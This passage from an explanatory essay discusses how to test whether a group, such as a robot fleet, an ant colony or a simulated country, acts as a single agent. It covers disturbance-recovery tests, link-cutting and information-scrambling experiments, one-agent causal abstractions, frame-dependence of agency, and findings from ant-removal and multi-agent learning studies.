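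The result also depends on what counts as an agent. Suppose 30 of the 40 non-agents that passed the original test were bacteria, and someone then decided that bacteria are agents. Of the 58 systems that recovered, 48 would now be agents, or 83 percent, even though the experimental results had not changed. The choice of non-agents also matters. The test would look excellent if the only non-agents tested were rocks, so an experimenter who wants to know how often non-agents pass should include thermostats and computer clusters.

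## How can a test tell one agent from many parts that recover side by side?

Suppose five of the ten warehouse robots stop at the same moment, and each restarts by itself after a random delay that doesn't depend on the others. The delays average 20 minutes and follow an exponential distribution, so a stopped robot is equally likely to restart in the next minute however long it has already waited. After t minutes, each of the five is still stopped with probability e^(−t/20), and the fleet's expected output, as a share of normal, is

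1 − 0.5·e^(−t/20).

This matches the earlier example of a fleet that lost half its function and recovered in 32.2 minutes. A coordinated team that divided the work during its repairs could produce the same recovery curve.

Records of individual robots contain more information than the average curve. Suppose that in another fleet a supervising program restarts all five robots together, after one random delay with the same distribution. The two fleets' curves, averaged over many runs, are identical. But after 14 minutes, when each robot has an even chance of being back, either all five robots in the supervised fleet are back or none are. Five independent robots produce one of those two results in only one run in 16.

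Even a clear statistical dependence between robots doesn't show that they work together. If a power cut stopped the five robots, they would all restart when the electricity came back, though none had influenced another. To test for integration, an experimenter has to interfere with the parts and with the links between them.

### Making up for lost parts

One way to do this is to disable some parts permanently, so that function can't return just because they restart. If the experimenter disables four robots and the other six carry on as before, the fleet delivers 60 parcels an hour. If it delivers 92, the six have made up 32 of the 40 missing parcels, or 80 percent of the loss. In general,

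compensation = (F − F₀) / (B − F₀),

where F is the observed output, B is the baseline, and F₀ is what the undamaged parts would deliver if they changed nothing.

The remaining robots can compensate only if they have spare capacity. To reach 92, each has to deliver about 15 parcels an hour instead of 10. If no robot can manage more than 12, the fleet can't exceed 72, which is 30 percent compensation, however well the robots coordinate. The experimenter should measure each robot's maximum rate before the test.

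Output can also rise without coordination, because four fewer robots means less traffic in the aisles. To control for this, the experimenter can let the four robots drive their usual routes without carrying anything. If the other six still deliver 92, lighter traffic doesn't explain the rise.

A simple load balancer could still be the reason the other robots compensate. This program sends each new order to whichever robot has the shortest queue. When four robots stop working, their queues stop moving, so new orders go to the other six. The program needs no goal or record of normal output. Such compensation shows that the parts affect one another's work, but not that the whole is an agent. *Is Collective Agency a Coherent Idea?* notes that robots' boundaries come from outside them, and this is still true of the fleet.

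### Cutting the links

To find out whether compensation depends on the links between robots, an experimenter can use a crossed design, which tests every combination of two conditions. Here the disturbance is present or absent, and the links are intact or cut. These invented figures are parcels an hour after the fleet has settled:

| | All robots working | Four robots disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Links intact | 100 | 92 |
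| Links cut | 95 | 57 |

The links add 5 parcels an hour on an ordinary day (100 − 95) and 35 when four robots are missing (92 − 57). The difference, 30, is the interaction, which measures how much more the links add when robots are missing. Without the links, losing the four robots cuts output by exactly 40 percent, from 95 to 57, as it would if the remaining robots changed nothing.

If the figure in the last cell were 87, the links would add 5 parcels in both columns and the interaction would be zero. The links would help with everyday work, but the robots wouldn't need them to make up for lost members. A negative interaction would mean that the links add less after the damage, perhaps because working robots waste time waiting for replies from disabled ones. If cutting the links made no difference in either column, the result would be as ambiguous as when jamming the radio causes no loss.

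The experimenter should choose in advance whether to measure losses as percentages or absolute amounts, because the choice can change the interaction. Suppose a disturbance takes a linked fleet from 100 to 60 and an unlinked one from 50 to 30. Both lose 40 percent, so there is no interaction in percentages. In absolute amounts, the linked fleet loses 40 and the unlinked one loses 20, which gives an interaction of −20. Cutting the links is also a disturbance, so the fleet needs time to settle before the experimenter disables any robots.

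The result depends on which links the experimenter cuts. Ten robots might be two teams of five, each of which deals with its own losses. Cutting every link would produce a large interaction, but cutting only the links between the teams would produce none. There are 511 ways to divide ten robots into two groups, so an experimenter who tries only one may miss the division that separates the teams.

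Integrated information theory identifies a single unit by finding the division that disrupts a system least. If even that division loses information about the system's past and future states, the system counts as a unit. In *Agency and Integrated Information in a Minimal Sensorimotor Model*, Aguilera, Alquézar and Bedia apply the theory to a model in which the environment affects a sensor, the sensor affects a motor, and the motor affects the environment. The motor also affects the sensor directly.

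When this extra connection is strong, the sensor and motor form the most integrated unit, but they are practically blind to the environment because the sensor responds mainly to the motor. When it is weak, the most integrated unit includes the environment. In between, at a strength of about 1.1, the boundary of the most integrated unit moves back and forth. Aguilera and colleagues suggest that agency belongs here, and they propose the measure

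A = ⟨|ΔΦ|⟩ − |⟨ΔΦ⟩|.

ΔΦ is the integration of the sensor and motor minus the integration of all three units, and the angle brackets mean an average over time. A is zero if ΔΦ is always 0.1, and 0.1 if ΔΦ alternates between 0.1 and −0.1. On this account, the most integrated system isn't the best candidate for an agent. For example, robots that responded only to one another would be highly integrated, but they would all drive into the pallet because they wouldn't respond to it.

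### Scrambling information

When an experimenter jams a radio link, the robots lose the messages altogether. A subtler intervention leaves the messages in place but makes them uninformative. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, use this idea to measure how much of a system's information about its environment helps it keep existing. They compare the system's normal viability with what its viability would be if someone scrambled the correlations between system and environment. They define viability as negative entropy, which is high while the system stays within a small set of possible states, as a living body does, and low once it could be in almost any state.

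They give three examples:

- If someone moves rocks from one field to another, the rocks are no more likely to crumble within a year, so a rock's information about its surroundings has almost no value to it.
- A hurricane moved to another stretch of warm ocean under cool air is about as viable an hour later as one left in place.
- A bird that has hidden food and remembers where is more likely to die if someone moves it to a random forest.

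A hurricane might well pass a recovery test, since it keeps its form as long as the ocean supplies energy. Scrambling distinguishes the hurricane from the bird because the bird's survival depends on its memory matching this particular forest.

Scrambling can also be partial. In a simulation by Kolchinsky and Wolpert, an agent starts in the middle of five squares and knows which one contains food. Each square is equally likely, so this knowledge amounts to log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. But the agent can eat from one square away, so it can reach food in any of the three middle squares without moving. It only needs to know whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or within reach, which takes 1.37 bits. Scrambling the rest doesn't reduce its viability, while scrambling everything reduces it by about 22 bits. *Semantic Information in a model of Resource Gathering Agents* (2023) reports a similar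 result for a simulated forager that senses the direction of its food: some of the correlations could be removed without reducing viability. An experimenter who scrambles a few messages and sees no effect should therefore scramble more before concluding that the system doesn't need its messages.

These experiments concern a system and its surroundings, but a test of integration has to scramble information between the parts. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest this but leave it for future work. In the warehouse, the experimenter could replay each robot's messages from another day. The robots would receive the usual number of messages in the usual form, but the messages wouldn't match what the other robots were doing. If deliveries fell, the fleet must have relied on that match.

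The experimenter should compare the replayed messages with silence, because false messages can themselves do harm. A robot that receives no messages may find a free aisle by trial and error, while one that receives yesterday's warnings may avoid the only open aisle. If a fleet does worse with replayed messages than with none, it is acting on their content. But a load-balanced fleet would be just as vulnerable if its load balancer received yesterday's queue lengths.

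Kolchinsky and Wolpert also propose a way to look for agents without deciding in advance where they are. A researcher would try different timescales and different boundaries between system and environment, and choose those for which the information matters most. They haven't settled which of their measures would work best for this.

### Predicting a group as if it were one agent

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) count a group as a collective agent if a model of the group as one rational agent correctly predicts the group's behavior, including its responses to interventions.

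For the warehouse, there would be two models. The detailed model contains ten robots, each with its own decisions. The simple model contains one agent, "the fleet", with one goal. Let y be an intervention on the robots and ω(y) the corresponding change in the simple model. Let V be everything the detailed model describes, τ(V) a summary of it, and V* what the simple model describes. The simple model is a valid abstraction if

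P(τ(V) after y) = P(V* after ω(y))

for every intervention that ω covers. This means the experimenter can change the robots, work out what all ten do and summarise the result, or change the single agent and work out what it does, and get the same answer.

Jørgensen and colleagues apply this to a common design for learning systems, in which an actor chooses the action that a critic rates most highly, and the critic tries to predict rewards accurately. Neither part aims at the reward itself. Suppose going left earns a reward 30 percent of the time and going right 50 percent. The critic learns these figures and the actor goes right. If someone raises the figure for left to 80 percent, the critic revises its prediction and the actor switches. A single agent that wanted the reward would do the same. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the one-agent model is a valid abstraction of a simple version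 of this system.

They then test a harder case in a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in all. Each country votes on how much to pollute. If a country pollutes by q and the world total is Q, a citizen's satisfaction is

aq − bq² − dQ²,

where a, b and d differ from person to person. The citizen gains from a moderate amount of local pollution and suffers from the world total. The interventions lower people's a, as a tax or a campaign might. In the detailed model, every citizen is a player, and the result is a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can do better by changing their own choice alone.

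In the simple model, each country is one agent whose satisfaction has the same form, Aq − Bq² − DQ². Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives the country's best choice:

q = A/(2B) − (D/B)·Q.

Jørgensen and colleagues trained a neural network on 1,000 interventions to work out how changes in the citizens' preferences alter A/B for each country. They used the simple model to predict pollution after 500 new interventions and compared it with a baseline that always predicted the pollution level from before any intervention. They tried three voting rules. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule, payments give citizens a reason to report their preferences honestly, and the country chooses the level with the highest total satisfaction. Median voting takes the middle vote, and random dictator lets one randomly chosen citizen decide.

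| Voting rule | Error of the one-agent model | Error of the baseline | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The VCG result is mainly a check that the method works, because the sum of the citizens' satisfaction has exactly the form that the simple model assumes. The median voting result is more informative, because a country using that rule was not guaranteed to behave like one agent with this kind of goal. Under random dictator, the predictions were worse than assuming no change.

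Once chance has picked the dictators, each country acts like one rational agent, its dictator. But a different citizen may decide next time, so the country has no stable goal that the network could infer from everyone's preferences. The failure in that last result may therefore reflect the lack of a lasting goal more than a lack of unity at any one moment.

This kind of prediction is a stronger test than recovery because it specifies a response to each intervention. Suppose the warehouse owner starts to pay double for parcels that leave by the north door. A single agent that wanted to maximise income would move robots there until the next robot would earn more elsewhere. Robots with private lists would carry on as before. Output hasn't fallen in either fleet, so a recovery test would have nothing to measure. Sometimes the one-agent model also predicts that a system will settle at a new level.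 If a tax makes citizens want less pollution, a country that returned to its old pollution level would pass a recovery test but contradict the one-agent model.

A test based on prediction can also fail, because any system fits a goal under which all outcomes are equally good. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its way of responding changes in at least some circumstances. They prove that, under certain conditions, parts whose rules never change can't form a non-trivial agent. Depending on the variables in the model, an ant colony in which every ant follows fixed rules might not qualify, however well the colony gets round an obstacle.

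A shared goal doesn't guarantee that two agents form a single agent either. Jørgensen and colleagues describe two agents that each choose 0 or 1. Both get 2 points if they both choose 1, 1 point if they both choose 0, and nothing if they differ. If both are at 0, neither gains by switching alone, so they may stay there. A single agent controlling both choices would always pick 1 for both. The pair therefore isn't a collective agent, unless each one chooses assuming that the other will adapt. In contrast, the procedure by Kenton and colleagues treated a human and a robot that shared a goal as one agent.

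The method also compares equilibria and doesn't measure the time a group takes to reach them. A fleet that adapts in an hour and one that adapts in a year could get the same result, so recovery time is still useful to measure separately. The simulated countries consist of 1,000 separate voters whose individual choices produce every result, so the success of the one-agent model doesn't make the many-agent model wrong, and on this account a group can be both one agent and many.

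### Information found only in the whole

Another approach is to look for information that no part has by itself. Hallgren (2025), in *Open Questions In Collective Agency*, illustrates this with an XOR gate, which outputs 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match. If the inputs are fair coin tosses, knowing just one doesn't help you predict the output, although the two together determine it. This one bit of information, available only from the inputs in combination, is called synergistic.

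O-information measures the balance between synergy and redundancy, where redundancy is information that several parts each have. It is the total correlation minus the dual total correlation. The total correlation is the sum of the parts' separate entropies minus their joint entropy. The dual total correlation is the joint entropy minus the uncertainty left about each part once you know all the others. For the two inputs and output of the XOR gate, O-information is (3 − 2) − (2 − 0) = −1 bit. For three copies of one coin toss, it is (3 − 1) − (1 − 0) = +1 bit. Hallgren suggests that an agent's boundary should enclose a region where O-information is strongly negative.

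There are reasons to doubt this. Two people could toss the coins in separate rooms, without any contact, and the comparison would still be synergistic. If every robot in a fleet has the information that the main aisle is blocked, that information is redundant, like the copied coin toss. Sharing it helps the robots recover together, but moves O-information toward redundancy, which is the wrong direction for this test.

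Hallgren treats synergy as one of four ways to locate agents:

| Approach | Where it places an agent | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Markov blankets | Inside a statistical boundary through which all influence between inside and outside passes | Cells, organs and whole organisms all have one |
| Causal emergence | At the scale where the present state best determines the next | It requires complete knowledge of how the system changes at each scale |
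| Synergy | Where the whole contains information that no part has | The calculation becomes unmanageable for large systems |
| Information geometry | Where dividing or joining parts makes it cheapest to update beliefs | The costs are hard to measure outside cognitive systems |

In causal emergence, a less detailed description of a system can predict better than a more detailed one. Suppose a fleet switches at random between three working arrangements, but once stopped it stays stopped. If an experimenter puts the fleet into one of these four states at random, the exact state gives 0.81 bits of information about the next exact state. If the experimenter only distinguishes "working" from "stopped" and makes each equally likely, the present state gives one full bit about the next. The broader description does better because it leaves out random detail. That makes it a good scale at which to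 describe the fleet, but the fleet is a poor example of an agent because it never restarts after stopping.

The approach from information geometry asks how many agents a system *should* have. If the cost of updating beliefs falls in proportion to the number of sub-agents K, and the cost of coordinating them rises in proportion to K, the total is lowest at

K* = √(λνd/C).

Here λ is the cost of changing beliefs, ν is how often the world changes, d is how far beliefs have to move, and C is the cost of coordinating each sub-agent. If the world changes four times as often, the best number of sub-agents doubles. Hallgren takes the formula from an unreleased paper. Even if it is right, a system may not have the best number of sub-agents. It is an open question whether the four approaches would find the same agents in the same system.

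### Looking for several signs together

Joseph and Joseph, in *Conserving Coherence Under Constraint*, propose that an organism under severe pressure often protects its coordination by becoming simpler. They call this the conservation of coherence and expect four signs to appear together:

1. The system has fewer ways to vary independently.
2. The links between its parts reorganise, so that the parts still active become more tightly coordinated.
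3. Certain protected variables, such as body temperature, stay within limits.
4. The system keeps the ability to return to its more complex way of working.

In the warehouse, the robots might respond to a power shortage by driving in a convoy. It takes ten numbers to describe the speeds of ten robots moving independently, but little more than one if they move in a convoy. A traffic jam looks the same by that measure, and its robots are also closely coupled, since each has to stop when the one in front does. But a useful convoy, unlike a jam, keeps something important going, such as urgent deliveries, and can break up again when the power returns. This is why Joseph and Joseph want all four signs. They class a system as indeterminate if it shows the first three but nobody has observed its recovery.

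Joseph and Joseph's best evidence comes from torpor, a state in which some animals lower their metabolism and body temperature to save energy. They cite a comparison of torpor with hypothermia in mammals of similar size. Metabolism and temperature fell in both, but only the animals in torpor lowered them in a coordinated way and defended a new, lower temperature. For dormant plants and invertebrates, they note that researchers haven't explicitly measured whether the remaining processes become more tightly linked. They also say it would count against their idea if systems routinely stayed complex beyond their limits without more failures of coordination.

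The proposal is about organisms and doesn't claim to identify agents. A dormant seed might show all four signs, and many people wouldn't call a seed an agent. But the proposal does give another reason to be careful with recovery times. Joseph and Joseph predict that a system that has simplified deeply, or for a long time, will need better conditions to return to its earlier state than those in which it simplified. A fleet might form a convoy when only two charging points are left and break it up only when four are working again. Someone who restored a third charging point and began timing then would record a slow recovery, even though the robots had stayed coordinated throughout.

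## Who decides what counts as normal function?

Before timing a recovery, an experimenter has to decide which parts belong to the system, what to measure, and which period counts as normal. Changing any of these choices can turn a pass into a failure, even if the system behaves the same way.

Suppose the ten warehouse robots normally deliver 100 parcels an hour and use 20 kilowatt-hours of electricity an hour. A pallet falls in the main aisle and deliveries drop to 60 an hour, but 25 minutes later they are back up to 95. The robots now take a longer route and drive faster, so they use 29 kilowatt-hours an hour for as long as the pallet stays there. The fleet has recovered if we measure deliveries, but not if we measure energy use, which remains 45 percent above normal.

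The fleet uses the extra energy to keep up its deliveries. Similarly, the cow in Conant and Ashby's example produces more heat in cold air to keep its blood warm. If an experimenter measured function by heat production, a healthy cow would fail the test for as long as the air stayed cold. A system usually has to let one quantity change to hold another steady against a lasting disturbance, so requiring every quantity to return to normal makes little sense.

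The choice of system boundary matters just as much. Suppose three robots each break a wheel, which cuts deliveries to 70, and a mechanic repairs one robot every 20 minutes. Deliveries reach 90 after 40 minutes and 100 after an hour. If the system is only the ten robots, it fails the test, because deliveries would have stayed at 70 without the mechanic's outside help. If the system is the whole warehouse, including the mechanic, it recovers in 40 minutes. But this recovery is poor evidence of agency in the robots, since the mechanic, who is already an agent, did all the repairs.

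Suppose that deliveries averaged 120 an hour until August, when the owner closed an aisle for good, and have averaged 100 since. After the pallet falls, the fleet gets back to 95. That is 5 percent below the average since August but 21 percent below the average before it. Comparison with a control fleet can correct for a drifting baseline, but it can't settle whether the drop in August is damage the fleet hasn't recovered from or a change in what counts as normal.

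### Agency relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that every measurement of agency depends on choices like these. They call such a set of choices a reference frame. They divide the definition by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde into four conditions and argue that an observer has to make a separate choice to apply each one:

1. An agent has a boundary. A person feeling the way with a stick may or may not include the stick, depending on what the person is doing. For a program that learns with a neural network, the boundary could enclose the whole network or just its last few layers.
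2. An agent is the source of its actions. A bird flaps its own wings, whereas a wall falls because a wrecking ball hits it. But a causal model's verdict depends on which variables it includes, as Kenton and colleagues accept.
3. An agent has a goal. Any behaviour fits some goal, so the observer needs a rule for deciding which goals are meaningful, such as a preference for simple ones.
4. An agent adapts. The observer has to decide whether a new response under a fixed rule counts, or only a change of rule.

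If agency depends on the choice of frame, "the fleet is an agent" is incomplete until someone specifies the frame, and so is "the fleet recovered". In a recovery test, the experimenter makes two of the frame's four choices openly, by specifying a boundary and using the function measure in place of a goal. The experimenter makes the other two less openly, by deciding what counts as the fleet's *own* recovery and whether a fixed rule for avoiding pallets counts as adapting.

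Abel and colleagues have so far made a purely philosophical argument, with no mathematical definition of a frame and no formal proof. They also call the choices arbitrary, but their examples show only that there is often more than one plausible choice. Some choices may still be better than others. For example, an experimenter could draw a boundary around five robots and half the ceiling lights, but would probably learn nothing from it. They leave open how to choose a frame, though they suggest that predictive power could be a guide.

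### The intentional stance

That suggestion comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose *True Believers* (1981) describes three ways to predict what something will do. The physical stance uses its physical make-up and the laws of physics. The design stance assumes that it works as designed, which is how most people predict when an alarm clock will ring. In the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly.

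The intentional stance can be made to fit almost anything. Dennett imagines a lectern that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. We could predict from this that it will stay put, and it does. He dismisses the case because everyone already knew that the lectern wouldn't move, so the beliefs and desires add no predictive power. In his view, anyone can adopt the stance, but whether it succeeds is an objective fact.

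Predicting what people will do from their goals works because those goals stay the same when the details change. In Dennett's example, someone telephones Mrs. Gardner, who repeats that the caller will be home within the hour with the boss and asks for a bottle of wine. Anyone who overhears her can predict that a car will arrive carrying two people and a bottle. A Martian who used only physics would have to calculate every turn and every touch of the brakes to make the same prediction. Dennett writes that such patterns absorb physical disturbances, which is what a recovery test checks for. If a road is closed, the caller will probably take another one and still arrive with the wine.

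*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* discusses when it is worth describing behaviour in terms of goals. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many different things it senses, and no single chemical explanation covers just those behaviours. In every case, though, the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it. By this standard, a thermostat is a weak case for describing behaviour in terms of goals, because one simple mechanism explains everything it does.

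Several descriptions may work for the same system. An economist might describe a foraging ant colony as a market in which scent trails act as prices. A biologist might describe it as a single organism, and a cognitive scientist as a network that processes information. One objection is that these descriptions are neither true nor false, only more or less fruitful, because the ants behave the same way whatever observers imagine.

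The objection is right about the ants, but the choice of description still affects a recovery test. If an experimenter moves the food, the economist might measure how long the foragers take to redistribute, the biologist how long the colony takes to regain its lost weight, and the cognitive scientist how long the old trail takes to fade. These times could be very different even though all three would be facts about the ants.

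### Keeping a level and finishing a task

Suppose the robots deliver the day's last parcel at four o'clock. Deliveries then stay at zero until morning. If we measure function in parcels per hour, this looks like a collapse, even though the fleet has finished its work.

Leaf and colleagues distinguish between maintenance goals, which require a system to keep something in a desired state, and achievement goals, which require it to get something done. They describe an autonomous vehicle driving home through mountains after a delivery. A boulder blocks the road, so the vehicle drops its empty containers to climb a steep slope. Later it gets stuck in sand and lets air out of its tyres for better grip. Softer tyres change how it steers, so it adjusts its steering. Its load and tyre pressure never return to their earlier values, and the vehicle might not have got home if they had.

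For goals like this, they replace the return to baseline with the chance of success before a deadline, as Leaf and Adams did for groups of robots. Let G mean that the system achieves its goal, s₀ its starting state, δ the disturbance and t the time allowed. The system is resilient to δ if

P(G | s₀, δ; t) ≥ θ,

where θ is the lowest acceptable probability. If θ is 0.9 and the vehicle gets home in time on 93 percent of disturbed journeys, it is resilient, even if it always arrives with soft tyres and no containers.

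Someone still has to choose t and θ, and the choice can determine which system does better. In Leaf and colleagues' maze, seven combinations of blocked exits and open doors leave a way out. The robot that plans the shortest path is usually quick but gets out in only six of them, while the robot that explores corridor by corridor gets out in all seven. If the combinations are equally likely, the planner reaches any required success rate up to about 86 percent sooner than the explorer, but only the explorer can meet a higher requirement.

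### Groups with no fixed normal state

Some groups may have no normal level to return to. In *Struggling with change*, Schweitzer, Zingg and Casiraghi (2022) compare a bridge with a human collective, such as a company or a team of volunteers. Engineers plan a bridge for a certain number of cars an hour, and that number still applies after an earthquake. In a collective, people come and go, relationships change quickly and disruptions of all sizes keep arriving. Schweitzer and his colleagues argue that this leaves no reference state to recover to, and no clear way to tell a shock from ordinary life.

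They measure resilience from two other quantities. Robustness, R, describes how solid the group's present structure is. Adaptivity, A, describes how many options the group has for changing that structure. Resilience is

R(A_max − A) + A(R_max − R).

With both maximum values set to 1, this gives the following scores:

| | Adaptivity 0.1 | Adaptivity 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
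| Robustness 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.18 |

The idea is that a group with a good structure does better with few ways to change, because it has a lot to lose, while a group with a poor structure needs many.

They applied the measure to volunteers who fix bugs in Gentoo, an operating system, using records of 45,086 task assignments. Robustness was high when people handled similar numbers of tasks. Adaptivity was high when more people were assigning tasks than six months earlier. In late 2004, a developer known in the literature as Alice began to hand out most of the work. At first this drew more people in, so adaptivity rose while robustness fell. But the group came to depend on her, and when she left suddenly in March 2008, it struggled for several years.

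Someone who measured only how efficiently the group assigned its work would have thought it was doing well shortly before it failed. This is a good reason to look at a group's structure as well as its output. The claim that collectives have no reference state is less convincing, because Schweitzer and colleagues themselves write that the volunteers took years to reach a "comparable level of operation". That compares the group with its own past, so some measures can have a baseline even if the network of relationships has no normal shape. Their score measures how a group is organised and how it could change, but not whether the group acts as a single agent, so it doesn't replace a test of agency.

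### Returning to a path

An embryo disturbed halfway through its development should still become the adult it would otherwise have become, not return to the state it was in before the disturbance. The biologist C. H. Waddington called this homeorhesis. *A minimal scenario for the origin of non-equilibrium order* (2024) distinguishes homeostatic systems, which maintain a fixed state, from homeorhetic ones, which maintain a typical path from one state to another. Waddington pictured development as a ball rolling down through branching valleys, whose sides guide it back if something pushes it off course.

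To test for homeorhesis, an experimenter has to decide whether a system that resumes its path behind schedule has recovered. Suppose a new robot fleet should deliver 100 + t parcels an hour on day t. On day 10 a software fault stops the improvement, and the fleet stays at 110 parcels an hour until day 30. It then improves at the normal rate again, but remains 20 parcels an hour behind schedule. If lateness is acceptable, the fleet recovers in 20 days. If it has to be within 10 percent of the schedule, it recovers in 90 days, because the target reaches 200 on day 100 and the gap is then 10 percent of the target, even though the fleet never catches up.

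The recovery band may also need to change width as an organism develops. *Dimensional reduction and adaptation-development-evolution relation in evolved biological systems* (2024) describes an hourglass pattern in development, in which related species become more alike up to the middle stage and then diverge. If individuals of one species vary in a similar way, a band that suits the adult would be too wide for the middle stage.

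Returning to a path is no better a sign of agency than returning to a state. In *Homeorhesis in Waddington's Landscape by Epigenetic Feedback Regulation*, Matsushita and Kaneko (2019) model how the valleys could form through slow feedback between gene activity and chemical changes that regulate the genes. *A minimal scenario for the origin of non-equilibrium order* describes an even simpler mechanism, in which random resets make a cell's route from birth to division less variable. Neither mechanism needs anything that acts towards a goal.

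### A better method or a new goal

A system can also learn from a disturbance. While the pallet blocks the main aisle, the robots might learn to deliver 125 parcels an hour by using one-way traffic through the side aisles, and keep doing this after someone removes the pallet. Their delivery rate would then stay above the recovery band, so they would fail the test for improving unless the experimenter had removed the band's upper limit.

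Recovery is harder to judge when the goal changes. Suppose a bakery loses its oven and starts to sell sandwiches made with another baker's bread. Its own bread production stays at zero, but its income may recover. Leaf and colleagues call a change of goal a transformation, including cases where an agent realises it can no longer achieve its goal and picks another. They exclude transformations from their definition of resilience.

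Some theories treat the ability to change goals as a more advanced form of agency. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) ranks goal-switching and goal-generating above simple goal-directedness. López-Díaz and Gershenson use "open-endedness" to mean a system's ability to rebuild the variables and norms that define its own future viability. If these theories are right, the recovery criterion may work best for simple agents and wrongly exclude some of the most sophisticated ones.

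But allowing changed goals could excuse any failure. Someone could claim that a fleet stuck at 60 parcels an hour now prefers less work. To support the claim that a goal has changed, we need evidence from a new disturbance that threatens the supposed goal. If the bakery's bread supplier closes and the bakery finds another, it probably does want to sell sandwiches. If the fleet prefers less work, it should resist when the experimenter gives it more.

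### Fixing the choices in advance

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, either from behaviour or from a system's internal workings. A defender of the recovery criterion can reply that a verdict may depend on a frame of reference and still be checkable. A passenger's speed depends on whether we measure it against the train or the ground, but people who choose the ground should all get the same answer. Similarly, anyone can check the claim that ten robots, without the mechanic, got their deliveries back to within 10 percent of last month's average in 25 minutes.

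The recovery test works only if the experimenter chooses the system's boundary, the measure of function and the baseline period before running it. Two options for each give eight possible combinations, or frames. Suppose a system that doesn't really recover has a 20 percent chance of seeming to in any one frame. If the frames were independent, it would have an 83 percent chance (1 − 0.8⁸) of seeming to recover in at least one. The real figure would be lower if the frames shared the same data, but an experimenter who chose the frame afterwards could still often find an apparent recovery.

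After reporting the result in the chosen frame, the experimenter should repeat the analysis in the others. If the fleet recovers in seven of the eight frames, the result doesn't depend much on the choice of frame. If it recovers only in frames that include the mechanic, the repair comes from the mechanic.

The reply is limited because Abel and colleagues give no rules for converting a verdict about agency from one frame to another, as physicists can convert a speed measured from a train into one measured from the ground. Two people who prefer different frames may therefore have no way to reconcile their verdicts. Agreement between frames also means little if all of them are poor. One way to compare frames is to check which best predicts the system's response to new interventions, as in the test of the five simulated countries.

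Fixing the choices in advance is also difficult when a system changes its own goals, because the experimenter can't know what it will come to treat as normal. A bakery that switched to selling sandwiches would fail a test based on its bread production. The experimenter could then propose sandwich income as the new measure of function, but would have to fix it before the next disturbance and test the bakery again.

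## What have disturbance experiments found?

Researchers have removed workers from ant colonies, rearranged the surroundings of learning programs and flown simulated drones into rows of obstacles. Most wanted to know how well a group copes or why some of its members do so little, and none set out to test whether a group is one agent. Their results still matter for the recovery criterion because they show what recovers, how quickly, and sometimes which parts the recovery depends on.

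### Ants that stand in for lost workers

More than half the workers in a colony of ants, bees, wasps or termites may be inactive at any one time, according to *Explaining workers’ inactivity in social colonies from first principles*. A common explanation is that the idle insects are a reserve for when the colony loses workers or suddenly has more to do. Charbonneau, Sasaki and Dornhaus (2017) tested this in *Who needs ‘lazy’ workers?* by removing active workers and, separately, inactive ones from colonies of the ant *Temnothorax rugatulus*.

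Within a week of losing active workers, the colonies were as active as before, and the replacements were still working two weeks after the removal. Before the removal, the most active fifth of the ants were mainly nurses and foragers. Two weeks after it, the most active ants were mainly ones that had been idle or had wandered without a clear task. But when the researchers removed inactive ants, no other ants became inactive to replace them.

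This is better evidence than a recovery time alone, because the lost ants stayed away and the records show that the rest made up for them. However, activity measures effort rather than results, so a colony could be as busy as before and still raise fewer young.

It is less clear that the colony as a whole brought its activity back. *Randomness as a driver of inactivity in social groups* describes a simpler explanation, in which each insect starts a task only when the need for it reaches that insect's threshold. Suppose hungry larvae give off a signal that grows by 4 units an hour, and each ant that feeds them reduces it by 1 unit an hour. The first of ten ants starts feeding them when the signal reaches 1, the second when it reaches 2, and so on up to 10. The signal rises until four ants are feeding the larvae, and then it holds steady.

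If someone removes those four ants, the signal rises again until the next four start, and feeding returns to its old level. If someone removes the six idle ants instead, the signal doesn't change, the same four carry on, and no ant becomes idle to replace those removed. This invented colony reproduces both results from the real colonies, although each ant responds only to the larvae and nothing compares the colony's activity with its earlier level.

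An experimenter could check this explanation by removing the active ants and feeding the larvae by hand. If the idle ants respond only to hungry larvae, they should stay idle even though the colony is short of workers. If they do, the recovery gives no particular reason to describe the colony as an agent. This wouldn't prove that the colony isn't one, since brain cells also respond to local signals.

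Bumble bees compensate differently from the ants. *Randomness as a driver of inactivity in social groups* cites experiments that removed the most active bees before the colony needed more defence or temperature control. The idle bees stayed idle, and bees that were already active did more. Someone who measured only the colony's total effort might not notice this difference. Charbonneau and colleagues also point out that no earlier study designed to test the reserve explanation had supported it, so their own result may not hold for other species.

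Embryos can compensate for parts that are in the wrong place. In 2012, Vandenberg, Adams and Levin reported that tadpoles with displaced facial organs still develop largely normal faces. Organs that start in unusual positions and end in the usual ones must take unusual routes, which in Nagel's terms is evidence of plasticity as well as persistence. But a normal face doesn't show whether something guides the face as a whole or whether each organ adjusts to its neighbours.

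### Learners that share their surprises

In a simulation, an experimenter can control whether the members of a group communicate. Keren and colleagues trained groups with and without communication in three simulated worlds. In the first, taxis carry passengers around a grid. In the second, Harvest, agents pick apples, which grow back faster when more apples are nearby. In the third, Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents stop picking and clean a river.

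The groups trained for 100,000 episodes. Then the researchers added walls, moved apples or passengers, or changed the agents' starting positions. The agents kept learning in the changed world. The researchers ran each experiment eight times and compared the average reward before and after the change.

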